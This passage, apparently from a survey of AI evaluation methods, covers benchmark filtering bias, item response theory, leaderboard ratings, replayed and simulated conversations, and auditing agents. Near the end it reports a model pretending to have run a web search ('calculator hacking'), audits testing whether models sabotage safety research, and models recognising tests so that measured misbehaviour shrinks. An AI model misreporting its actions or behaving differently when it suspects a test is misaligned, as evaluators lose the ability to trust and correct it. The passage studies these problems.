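Using several source models is the most common remedy. For the fourth round of the ANLI task, Kiela and colleagues gave the writers two models with different architectures, so that the items would not fit one model's weaknesses too closely. Li found that a larger panel reduces each member's penalty, but the part due to other panel members from the same line does not shrink along with it, so the panel should draw on many lines. Phang and colleagues say that a mixed panel would not remove the bias toward items on which annotators disagree.

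Another remedy is to leave the source models out of the ranking and list them separately, using new answers instead of those counted in the vote. Li also wants builders to name the panel's members and their model families, state how the rule treats ties and publish each model's result on every item. Readers could then judge whether a system that interests them is related to a panel member.

A builder can also make a second test with different models and see whether the ranking holds. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), which uses language models to write tests of secure coding, did this with 40 new scenarios and a separate set of models. The two rankings had a correlation above 0.9. Models that had helped to build one of the sets showed no systematic advantage or disadvantage on it, compared with models that had helped with neither. This is reassuring about large differences between models, but closely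 ranked models could still swap places at a correlation of 0.9. The source models here also wrote the items, which may create less bias than keeping only the items that the source models fail.

An evaluator can measure the penalty directly with an unfiltered control set. The penalty is the source model's shortfall on the filtered items minus its shortfall on the control items. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, BERT was 7.3 points behind RoBERTa on the questions that had fooled it and 0.2 behind on the control questions, so the penalty was 7.1 points. The control set has to be a random sample of everything people submitted. A sample of only the rejected questions would have the opposite bias, because the source model solved all of them.

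Kiela and colleagues give similar advice for benchmarks that grow in rounds. They suggest scoring every model on all rounds and on good fixed tests, perhaps giving more weight to recent rounds. Otherwise a new model could fail on something its predecessors had learned, and nobody would notice.

Builders who want mostly hard items can avoid the bias by keeping a random share of the easy ones and giving them more weight. In the first section's example, policy A fails on 16% of 1,000 requests and policy B on 24%, yet B looked far better on a test made only of A's 160 failures. Suppose the builder also keeps a random tenth of the 840 requests that A handled, or 84 requests, and counts each of them ten times. A then fails on 160 of a weighted total of 1,000, or 16%. B fails on 36 of the 160 requests and about 20 of the 84. Those 20 count as about 200, so B's estimated failure rate is close to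 24%.

The models are back in their true order, on a test with 244 requests instead of 1,000. But the results are noisier, because each of B's failures on the easy requests now counts ten times. B's estimate would typically be off by nearly 4 points, which is large compared with the real gap of 8. If the builder kept half of the easy requests and counted each one twice, the typical error would fall to a little over 1 point.

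## Can systems that answered different questions be placed on one scale?

Exam boards can compare students who took different exams if they know how hard each question was. Their main tool is *item response theory*, which puts each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale. Evaluators of language models now use this method to compare models that faced different questions and to shorten tests.

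### Ability and difficulty

The chance that a test-taker answers an item correctly is modelled as

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

where t is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The *discrimination*, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

Suppose a = 1 for every item. Model M gets 73% right on items of difficulty 0, and model N gets 50% right on items of difficulty 1.5. Solving the formula for t gives M an ability of about 1.0 and N an ability of 1.5, so N is more able despite its lower raw score. The formula also predicts how each model would do on the other's items, which nobody tested. M would get about 38% on N's items, and N would get about 82% on M's.

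The difficulties come from *calibration*. Other models answer all the items, and a program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of answers. The fit depends only on the gap t − b, so adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would not change it, and someone has to choose where zero lies.

Ability estimates can distinguish models with the same raw score. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that both got 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, but received abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The higher-rated model did better on the harder items, which in this case discriminated more and therefore counted for more. If every item had the same discrimination and guessing were impossible, equal scores on the same items would mean equal abilities.

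Ranking models by ability instead of accuracy moved 23% of them by more than ten places on one benchmark and 31% on another, though ten places is a small move among more than 3,000 models. The new order seems to be more than noise, because ability rankings from two random halves of WinoGrande had a correlation of 0.981, compared with 0.943 for accuracy rankings.

### A different test for each model

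*Computerised adaptive testing* chooses items to suit each test-taker:

1. Start with an item of medium difficulty.
2. Estimate the test-taker's ability from all the answers so far.
3. Pick the unused item that would reveal most about someone of that ability.
4. Repeat until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out.

In the formula above, an item's information is a²P(1 − P), which is highest when the test-taker has a 50% chance of success. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With a = 1, a hundred items at 50% give a standard error of 0.2. If the test-taker had a 95% chance on each item, the same precision would require more than 500 items.

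If the item bank is large enough, most models get about half of their items right. Their raw scores then provide almost no information, and the comparison depends on how difficult the items were.

Choosing items this way doesn't penalise a model as filtering does. The program uses the model's earlier answers to choose each item before the model answers it, whereas a builder who filters keeps items that the model has already failed.

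### Difficulty has to be the same for everyone

All of this assumes that two test-takers of equal ability are equally likely to answer any given item correctly. Psychometricians call it *differential item functioning* when an item is harder for some test-takers than for others of equal ability (*Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance*, 2024).

A test built from one model's mistakes breaks the assumption. Suppose a source model of ability 1 answers 1,000 items of difficulty 0 and fails 270, which become the test. The source model answers them again and gets 40% right, because many of its mistakes recur. An unrelated model of the same ability, whose mistakes fall on other items, gets 73% right. An evaluator who uses the original difficulty of 0 will estimate the unrelated model's ability as 1 and the source model's as −0.4.

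Recalibrating the items can't fix this, because the source model's score is right only if the items have a difficulty of 1.4, while the unrelated model's score is right only if they have a difficulty of 0.

Ordinary benchmarks have a milder version of this problem. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for items that favour some model families, such as Qwen or Llama, over others of equal ability. They used models from half the developers to find the items that depended least on family, then scored the other developers' models on only those items. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of pairs from different families swapped order. But among pairs originally within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% swapped on four of the five benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% for random subsets of the same size. No family gained consistently.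 A lead of less than a point between models from different families is therefore weak evidence that either is better.

Translation also changes difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated items with their English versions and found that difficulty differed significantly for 48.3% of the tested items in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and 31.8% in MMLU. So we can't simply use the same item difficulties to score a model tested in Swahili and one tested in English.

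A single scale also hides differences between kinds of ability. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, used 1,000 open-weight models to estimate one ability for science and technical subjects and another for everything else. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965, but picking the top 50 models by total score would still miss about 22% of the top 50 for technical work.

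### Adaptive benchmarks for language models

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) calibrated six benchmarks on 102 models and then tested six other models at many points during their training. To check the results, it used each model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests similar skills. The table shows how many places off the predictions were on average.

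| Items per benchmark | Random items, scored by accuracy | Random items, scored by ability | Adaptive items, scored by ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Ten adaptively chosen items did nearly as well as 500 random ones scored in the usual way. At ten items, more than half of the improvement came from the scoring method and the rest from the choice of items. At 500 items, adaptive selection barely improved prediction accuracy, but it still made scores fluctuate less from one point in training to the next.

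The method also avoids items with wrong answer keys, which accumulate in tests that keep the items models fail. Strong models tend to do no better than weak ones on a mislabelled item, so its discrimination is low and the program rarely selects it. In Hofmann and colleagues' 100-item tests, random selection included an average of 0.75 mislabelled MMLU items, compared with 0.01 for adaptive selection.

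Li and colleagues' system, ATLAS, stops testing a model once its ability estimate is precise enough, which took 30 to 89 items per benchmark. On HellaSwag, 41 of the 5,600 items gave ability estimates that differed from the full-benchmark ones by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. When the researchers left all 321 models of the Mixtral family out of the calibration for ARC, a set of science questions, the average error rose only from 0.084 to 0.091. It rose to 0.126 for models released after the calibration period, so the difficulty estimates seem to be more accurate for an omitted family than for newer models.

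*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extended adaptive testing to tasks with graded scores, such as summarising and translation. Its program ranks several models at once and uses its items on pairs of models whose order is still unclear. With about 2% of the items, it produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.75 with the full ranking, compared with 0.62 for random items. This means it put about seven in eight pairs in the correct order, instead of four in five.

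The program was right about 99% of the pairs it ranked confidently. But it declared 51% of pairs tied, compared with 26% using all the items, so much of that accuracy came from leaving pairs unranked. The savings also exclude the work of calibration, which they outweigh only after about 70 model evaluations.

Balkır and colleagues also compared their adaptive method with a fixed subset of the most discriminating items. They calibrated both on models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then ranked three models from other developers. The fixed subset ranked them perfectly in five of nine tests, but put them in roughly reverse order on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The adaptive method had a higher average correlation (0.76 against 0.63). With only three models, swapping one pair changes the correlation a lot, so the results suggest that fixed subsets can fail but are too few to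 estimate how often.

Researchers have since tried the same loop on safety tests, in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), and on medical questions, in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that different paths through a test make results harder to compare directly and to reproduce. They recommend keeping a complete log of every path.

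### Linking tests that share items or models

Testers replace items as they leak or become too easy. To keep scores comparable, they carry some *anchor items* over to the next version. Suppose the anchors' average difficulty is 0.5 on the old scale and 0.2 when the testers calibrate the new version separately. If the two scales have the same spread, adding 0.3 to every ability and difficulty in the new version puts them on the old scale.

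Anchors work only if their difficulty hasn't changed. If developers have trained newer models on the anchors, those items will look easy next to the new ones. Using the anchors' old difficulty values then makes the new items look harder, and the newer models more capable, than they really are.

Shared test-takers can also link separate scales. Li and colleagues split each benchmark into parts, calibrated the parts separately, and aligned the results using the models that had answered every part.

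Linking is least precise at the top of the scale. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) defines a scale with an anchor set and attaches newly generated items to it later, because the anchors may include too few useful items for a model outside the range of the original panel. Hofmann and colleagues point out that every item no calibration model solved gets the same maximum difficulty. A new model that solves some of these items is clearly better than the old ones, but the scale can't show by how much.

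The same method can link whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gave each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Fewer than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a score, but enough benchmarks had models in common to place them all on one scale. With WinoGrande's difficulty set to zero, the original GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65.

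This work underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to them.

A single capability number predicts most benchmark scores fairly well, but the exceptions follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. If a developer published only the coding scores, its models would get a higher capability number than if it published only the image scores. Missing scores are harmless only if the reasons they are missing are unrelated to how well the model would have done.

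The mix of benchmarks also affects the scale, since ten similar coding tests would pull it towards coding. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) therefore gives a benchmark less weight if its description closely resembles those of many others.

It can also be hard to tell whether newer models are more able in general or have improved on hard items in particular. Newer models tended to be more able in the AI agent data that *CurveShift* (2026) examines. When *CurveShift* let the discrimination of hard items vary freely, the estimated change in those items' relative difficulty was positive or negative depending on the setup of the calculation.

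### Ratings from head-to-head votes

Many open-ended requests have no answer key, so some leaderboards ask people which of two answers is better. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. Both models answer the same prompt, but across all votes, different models answer different prompts and are compared with different opponents.

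The leaderboard combines the votes with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ. The chance that i beats j is

πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ)

The Bradley-Terry model, which estimates strengths from pairwise votes, is the item response formula with a = 1 and an opponent's ability in place of an item's difficulty, where ability is the logarithm of strength. A's probability of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of their strengths. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, their strengths are in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1, so A should beat C 90% of the time even if the two are never compared directly. If no chain of shared opponents connects two groups of models, the votes contain no information about how the groups compare.

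It also assumes that strength doesn't depend on the prompt. Suppose model M beats model N on 70% of coding prompts and 40% of all others. M wins 55% of contests if half the prompts are about coding, but only 46% if a fifth are, which is another rank reversal.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of Chatbot Arena prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Such shifts in the mix of prompts matter more when the leaderboard retires models, because a retired model's results come only from the old mix. In one of their simulations, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one type of task and 20% on another, and the second type gradually replaced the first. When D was retired halfway through, B kept its wins from the first type and rarely faced D on the second, and D's removal changed the order of the remaining models.

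### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues analysed about two million contests involving 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. They objected mainly that some developers could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

Scores include luck, so the highest of several scores tends to be too high. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. On the leaderboard's chess-style scale, 17 points is a small lead, equal to winning about 52% of votes. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise.

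That reply is correct, but a developer who publishes the best of many scores benefits from the noise. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the highest score among 27 identical copies would be a little over 20 points too high on average.

The two sides disagree about how large the effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in their summary, but about 50 points from testing 20 in their main text. Arena objects that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions differed, which the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

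New votes remove the effect of luck on the score, but not real differences between versions. When Singh and colleagues submitted two *different* versions of another model, the scores were 1,097 and 1,059. Arena considers it a benefit that developers can find their best version this way. The published score is then a fair estimate of how much Arena's voters like that version, but a developer who could try only one version had less chance to learn what they like.

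Developers also learn from the prompts they receive. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of the leaderboard's data. They trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a fixed rival on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its MMLU score fell slightly. Arena responds that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge and doesn't represent the live leaderboard. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena data can help on similar prompts, but not how much it would raise a model's rank on the leaderboard.

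Some of the disagreement is about which models count as open. Arena says open models took part in 40.9% of contests and that the researchers wrongly reported 8.8%. Their paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models with public weights, for a total of 38.6%.

Arena says that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that larger companies submit more because they build more. It promised to mark retired models clearly. If a developer tests more than 10 versions in parallel, Arena also plans to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model receives 2,000 new votes. That would remove most of the luck in the score, but would not fix unequal access to prompts.

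### Ratings that ignore duplicates

Bradley–Terry ratings also assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C. This fails in rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Each wins half of its games against the other two, so Bradley–Terry gives all three the same strength and predicts that each has a 50% chance of beating either of the others, although those results are certain.

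Now suppose someone enters a second copy of scissors. Counting a draw as half a win, the average results become:

| Player | One copy of each | Two copies of scissors | Against the equilibrium mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Paper | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Scissors | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Rock moves into the lead although nobody's play has changed. Anyone who can add models or prompts to a leaderboard could raise a favourite's ranking in this way.

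*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed *Nash averaging*, which scores each player against an equilibrium mix of opponents that no player can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, the mix is one third rock, one third paper and one third scissors. If you add a second copy of scissors, the two copies split the scissors third between them, so the ratings don't change.

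For tests made of tasks, one player chooses the model and the other tries to make it fail by choosing the tasks. In the first section's example, policy A fails on 10% of X requests and 40% of Y requests, while policy B fails on 25% of X requests and 20% of Y requests. The equilibrium mix is four sevenths X and three sevenths Y, and both policies fail on about 22.9% of it. This result would not change if we added a thousand more copies of the Y requests, or if we added policy C, which never fails on X and always fails on Y, although adding C reversed the order of A and B under minimax regret.

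*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested two rating methods by adding more and more near-copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Elo ratings, which come from chess, became steadily more distorted, while equilibrium ratings changed much less. The paper cautions that the language model that judged the answers may have favoured Gemini models, so the rankings of particular models deserve less trust than the comparison of methods.

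Protection against duplicates is harder to guarantee in games with more than two players, for example when one player chooses the prompt and two others choose competing models. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that some extensions of Nash averaging to such games lose this protection and proposes a rating that keeps it.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that Nash averaging can end up judging models on only a few tasks, even when results on many more are available. With raw failure rates, a single impossible task would take all the weight and leave every model tied, much as it does with worst-case scores. The paper also objects that if a rating ignores duplicate tasks, evaluators have no way to give an important task more weight. Some duplicates are informative, because users may send the same kind of request repeatedly. If real requests follow the first section's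 80/20 mix, users would notice A's 8-point lead, but the tie at 22.9% would hide it.

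## How can systems be compared when each conversation takes its own course?

The rating methods in the last section combine answers to separate questions, but in a conversation, what the user writes next depends on what the system has said. Suppose two customers each write "My order is wrong" to a different chatbot. One chatbot asks which item is wrong, and the other starts refunding the whole order. The first customer then names an item, while the second objects to the refund. No second message would make sense in both conversations.

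An evaluator can compare systems in two ways. *Replay* means stopping a recorded conversation at some point and asking each system for the next reply. Every system faces the same situation, but an older system helped create it. In a *live* test, each system holds its own conversations with a person or a program that simulates one.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose the older system misunderstood the user in 30% of the recorded conversations. New system M would misunderstand the user just as often. New system N would do so in only 5% of its conversations, but it is worse at recovering from a misunderstanding.

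| System | Fails after a misunderstanding | Fails otherwise | Failure rate in replay | Failure rate live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 10% | 6% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| N | 20% | 4% | 8.8% | 4.8% |

Replay puts M ahead because it often tests N on recovering from mistakes that N would rarely have made.

### Replaying real conversations

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a way to build evaluations from production conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues later tested the approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and had a new model write the next reply. Another model checked that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they ran the same checks on its real conversations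 to see how well the earlier results had predicted its behaviour.

Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. When the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of prompts that had caused trouble before. But replay's predictions of GPT-5.4's actual rates were no more accurate overall than assuming the rates hadn't changed since GPT-5.2.

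Williams and colleagues also measured how much the older model's influence mattered. In the notation of the first section, with GPT-5.2 as A and GPT-5.4 as B, the forecast estimates L(B, R(A)). Once GPT-5.4 was in use, they could replay its own conversations, which estimates L(B, R(B)). The gap between these two estimates comes from differences between the two sets of recorded conversations. Any gap between the second estimate and the rate in real use comes from differences between the test environment and the product.

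Differences between the test environment and the product's environment caused most of the largest forecast errors. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 incidents per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. With a perfect copy of the product's environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

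This is reassuring for a developer replacing a model with its close successor. It is weaker evidence about a rival model with a very different manner, because its users might soon be having different conversations. Replay also scores a single reply, so it can miss problems that build up over many turns, although Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns. They excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, and they warn that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million.

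Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. Evaluators could use WildChat to compare different companies' models, but every model would be continuing conversations that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had begun.

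Replay is harder for agents that use tools, because a new agent may run a command that nobody ran in the original session. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the result. A judge comparing real and simulated continuations mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services. The original session is less useful when the new agent takes a very different path.

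### Simulated users

Live tests with people are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks have a language model play the user. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the simulated customer gets a written goal, and a program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers with 451 people, keeping the same agent and 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models they tried as customers, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. The simulated customers were politer and volunteered more information. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed fragments and took eight turns, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three.

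An easy customer may raise every agent's score equally, which would keep the comparison fair. But an agent that is good at drawing details out of impatient people gains little from a customer who volunteers everything. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested only one agent with people, so their results can't show whether a ranking would change.

An average can also hide the gap between simulated and real users. In Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues' *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the same agent succeeded on 67.0% to 75.9% of 115 shopping tasks, depending on which of four models simulated the customer. With participants in the United States, it succeeded on 45.2% of a harder set of 18 tasks. The researchers had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of simulated success, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average for this set was 50%, only about 5 points higher than with real participants.

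Simulation underestimated the agent's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others, with an average gap of about 15 points within each level of simulated success. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that had always failed in simulation and 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. Part of this pattern comes from how the tasks were chosen, since a task that failed in all five simulated runs can't score lower on another try. The results also depended on who took part. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

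### Does the choice of simulator change the ranking?

*EIBench* (2026) ranked 15 models by how well they improved a simulated user's mood, first with Qwen3-Max as the user and then with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. People also talked to pairs of unnamed models and chose the better one.

| Model | Rank with Qwen3-Max as user | Rank with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as user | Rank with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
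| Qwen3-Max | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 2 | 9 |

Each simulator ranked its own model far higher than the other simulator did. The simulator also scores the conversation, so the difference could come from how it talks, how it scores, or both. With those models left out, the two simulators' rankings correlated at 0.93 with each other, but only at 0.82 and 0.70 with the human ranking, so agreement between simulators is not enough to show that people would agree with them.

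Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had used agents to make things such as web apps and games. They compared each simulator's ranking of nine agents with a ranking based on real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent. The simulator that agreed most with the real users' ranking had a correlation of 0.67, meaning it put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order. The simulator with the best overall score for realism and usefulness matched on about 26. One language model labelled the reactions in both the real and the simulated sessions, so its mistakes could have affected the agreement.

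A simulated user can also apply different standards to different agents without anyone noticing. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues told a simulated user to excuse one chosen agent's errors. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but four existing methods of checking simulators failed to detect the favouritism. Even without such instructions, a simulated user who wanted a logo and banner responded about as positively to an agent that supplied only prompts for making the images as to one that made the image files.

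It is also not enough for a simulator to sound human. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) found that the most human-like simulators did not always reproduce both how often and in what ways an agent failed with real users. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) chose its simulator by asking five experts to rate the realism of six candidates. That is a reasonable first check, but it doesn't show that tests with the simulator rank systems correctly.

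### Auditing agents

An auditing agent plays the user and also makes up the user's surroundings. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, a model called the auditor receives a description of a scenario and writes the target model's instructions, the user's messages and the results of any tools the target uses. Anthropic has adapted such agents to compare different developers' models directly, in an exercise with OpenAI.

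Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built on Petri to test whether four models would sabotage safety research. They gave every target the same scenario descriptions and the same auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the targets, but the rest depended on how each conversation went. The auditor sometimes changed the task. For example, it turned a project on improving a model's mathematics into one on doing students' homework for them, and some targets refused the new task.

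The auditor can also go back to an earlier point and try again, and often does when the target refuses or mentions being tested. A single scenario can therefore have several branches. Souly and colleagues report results for the last branch, for any branch and as an average over all branches.

These counts can rank targets differently. Suppose the auditor allows up to three branches and starts a new one whenever the target mentions a test. Two targets each misbehave in 5% of branches, independently of whether they mention a test. The first mentions a test in half of its branches and the second in a fifth. If misbehaviour in any branch counts, the first scores 8.5% and the second 6.1%, because the first gets more branches. The other two counts give 5% for both. But the last branch understates how often a target recognises tests, because the auditor keeps trying until the target stops mentioning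 them. The first target would mention a test in only 12.5% of last branches.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. A language model had flagged some conversations, but every one that people then checked was a false alarm, so ranking the models by flags would have been misleading. A low rate may also mean only that the auditors' search missed something, a problem they share with attackers who search for failures. Anthropic says that differences between models' rates might partly reflect its failure to find the version of a scenario most likely to cause trouble.

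Petri keeps changing. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make tests more realistic. Petri 3.0 added a tool that imitates real deployment conditions, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations*. An evaluator comparing a new model with an old one should therefore run both on the same version.

### When some systems recognise the test

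Two systems that receive the same messages can still face unequal conditions if one recognises more often that it is being tested. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 said it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning, compared with 26.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Suppose two models both misbehave in 10% of situations that they take to be real and 2% of those that they recognise as tests. If one recognises 12.7% of tests and the other 26.5%, their measured misbehaviour rates would be about 9.0% and 7.9%. The model that recognises more tests would look safer, although both would behave alike in real use. The distortion could be larger, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

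When a model recognises that it is being tested, the result can also become almost uninformative. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The testing company Apollo Research saw no extreme misalignment in early versions of the model, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not treat the result as much evidence either way. There is also no standard correction. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 report more misbehaviour when the models are less aware of being tested, while researchers have found the opposite pattern in some other models.

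Replaying ordinary chats largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to pick out tests, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of traditional tests. Auditors can also be made more realistic. In a project from Anthropic's fellows programme, giving the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code raised its success rate in a realism comparison from 4.6% to 32.8%. Targets did not cheat on their tasks at a significantly different rate, so the less realistic audits may not have distorted that result much.

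### Partial remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to start every system from the same opening and let the conversations diverge from there. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues start from a real user's first message and files, give each agent a fresh workspace and allow up to 30 user messages. Every agent gets the same initial task, but the rest of the conversation can differ. Evaluators can also branch from later points in conversations recorded with each system under comparison. Results from different systems' recordings may conflict, however, as they did for policies A and B.

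Repeating each opening shows how much a result depends on chance. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) ran two models three times on each task with simulated users. The standard deviations of total scores were at most 2 points, but agreement between runs on individual chat tasks was only moderate (0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). At that level of agreement, the standard error of the average score would be about 1.7 times as large with 200 openings run five times each as with 1,000 openings run once each. Extra openings are therefore better than extra runs for estimating a system's average score. Extra runs are most useful for finding out which tasks the system fails.

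Repeating the comparison with several simulators reveals results that depend on just one of them. Evaluators should leave out any simulator based on a model under test. Using several simulators multiplies the cost of the evaluation and doesn't remove faults that they share. In *EIBench*, for example, both simulators rated the two Gemini models lower than people did.

Evaluators can also reweight recorded conversations to match the mix of situations a new system would encounter. In the example at the start of this section, counting misunderstandings as 5% of situations instead of 30% gives N's correct live failure rate of 4.8%. But the evaluator has to know the 5% figure, which probably requires some live conversations.

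Reweighting whole conversations becomes impractical after a few replies. Suppose the old system asked a clarifying question in 20% of its replies and the new one would do so in 60%. Each recorded reply with a question then counts three times, and each reply without one counts half. A conversation's weight is the product of these numbers, so after five replies the weights range from 1/32 to 243. A thousand recorded conversations of that length provide about as much information as 31 conversations with the new system. At ten replies, they provide about as much as one. Reweighting also can't supply kinds of conversation that the old system never had.

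Finally, evaluators can report how far the conversations diverged. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compare simulated users with real ones by sorting their messages into types, taking the smaller of the two groups' shares for each type, and adding these up. The same measure would work for the users of two systems. If 50% of messages from system A's users are refinements, 30% are bug reports and 20% are new requests, and the shares for system B are 60%, 10% and 30%, the overlap is 50 + 10 + 20 = 80%. High overlap can still be misleading. When they cut simulated sessions short, the sessions looked more like real ones, because the simulator normally went on for too long.

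None of these remedies shows how real users would respond. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area to check whether the ranking holds. The set people repeat can be small if one agent leads by a wide margin, but ranking agents that perform similarly may take nearly as many human conversations as the simulators were meant to replace.

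## How can deployed systems be compared when users change what they do?

Replays and simulated users help compare systems before a release. Afterwards, real users decide what to ask, and a better system can lead them to ask for harder things.

Suppose 90% of the tasks that users give an assistant are easy and 10% are hard. The assistant succeeds on 95% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones, or 89.5% overall. A new version succeeds on 97% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones. Users notice, and soon half of their tasks are hard. The overall success rate drops to 78.5%, although the new version is better at both kinds of task.

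| | Old mix (10% hard) | New mix (50% hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 89.5% | 67.5% |
| New system | 93.3% | 78.5% |

The company's records contain only the old system's 89.5% success rate on the old tasks and the new system's 78.5% on today's. To find out whether the new system does the old work better, an evaluator has to run it on a sample of old tasks, which gives the 93.3%. To find out how the old system would cope with today's requests, the evaluator needs the 67.5%. The 78.5% is the right figure for planning human review or customer support, because failures have risen from 105 per 1,000 tasks to 215.

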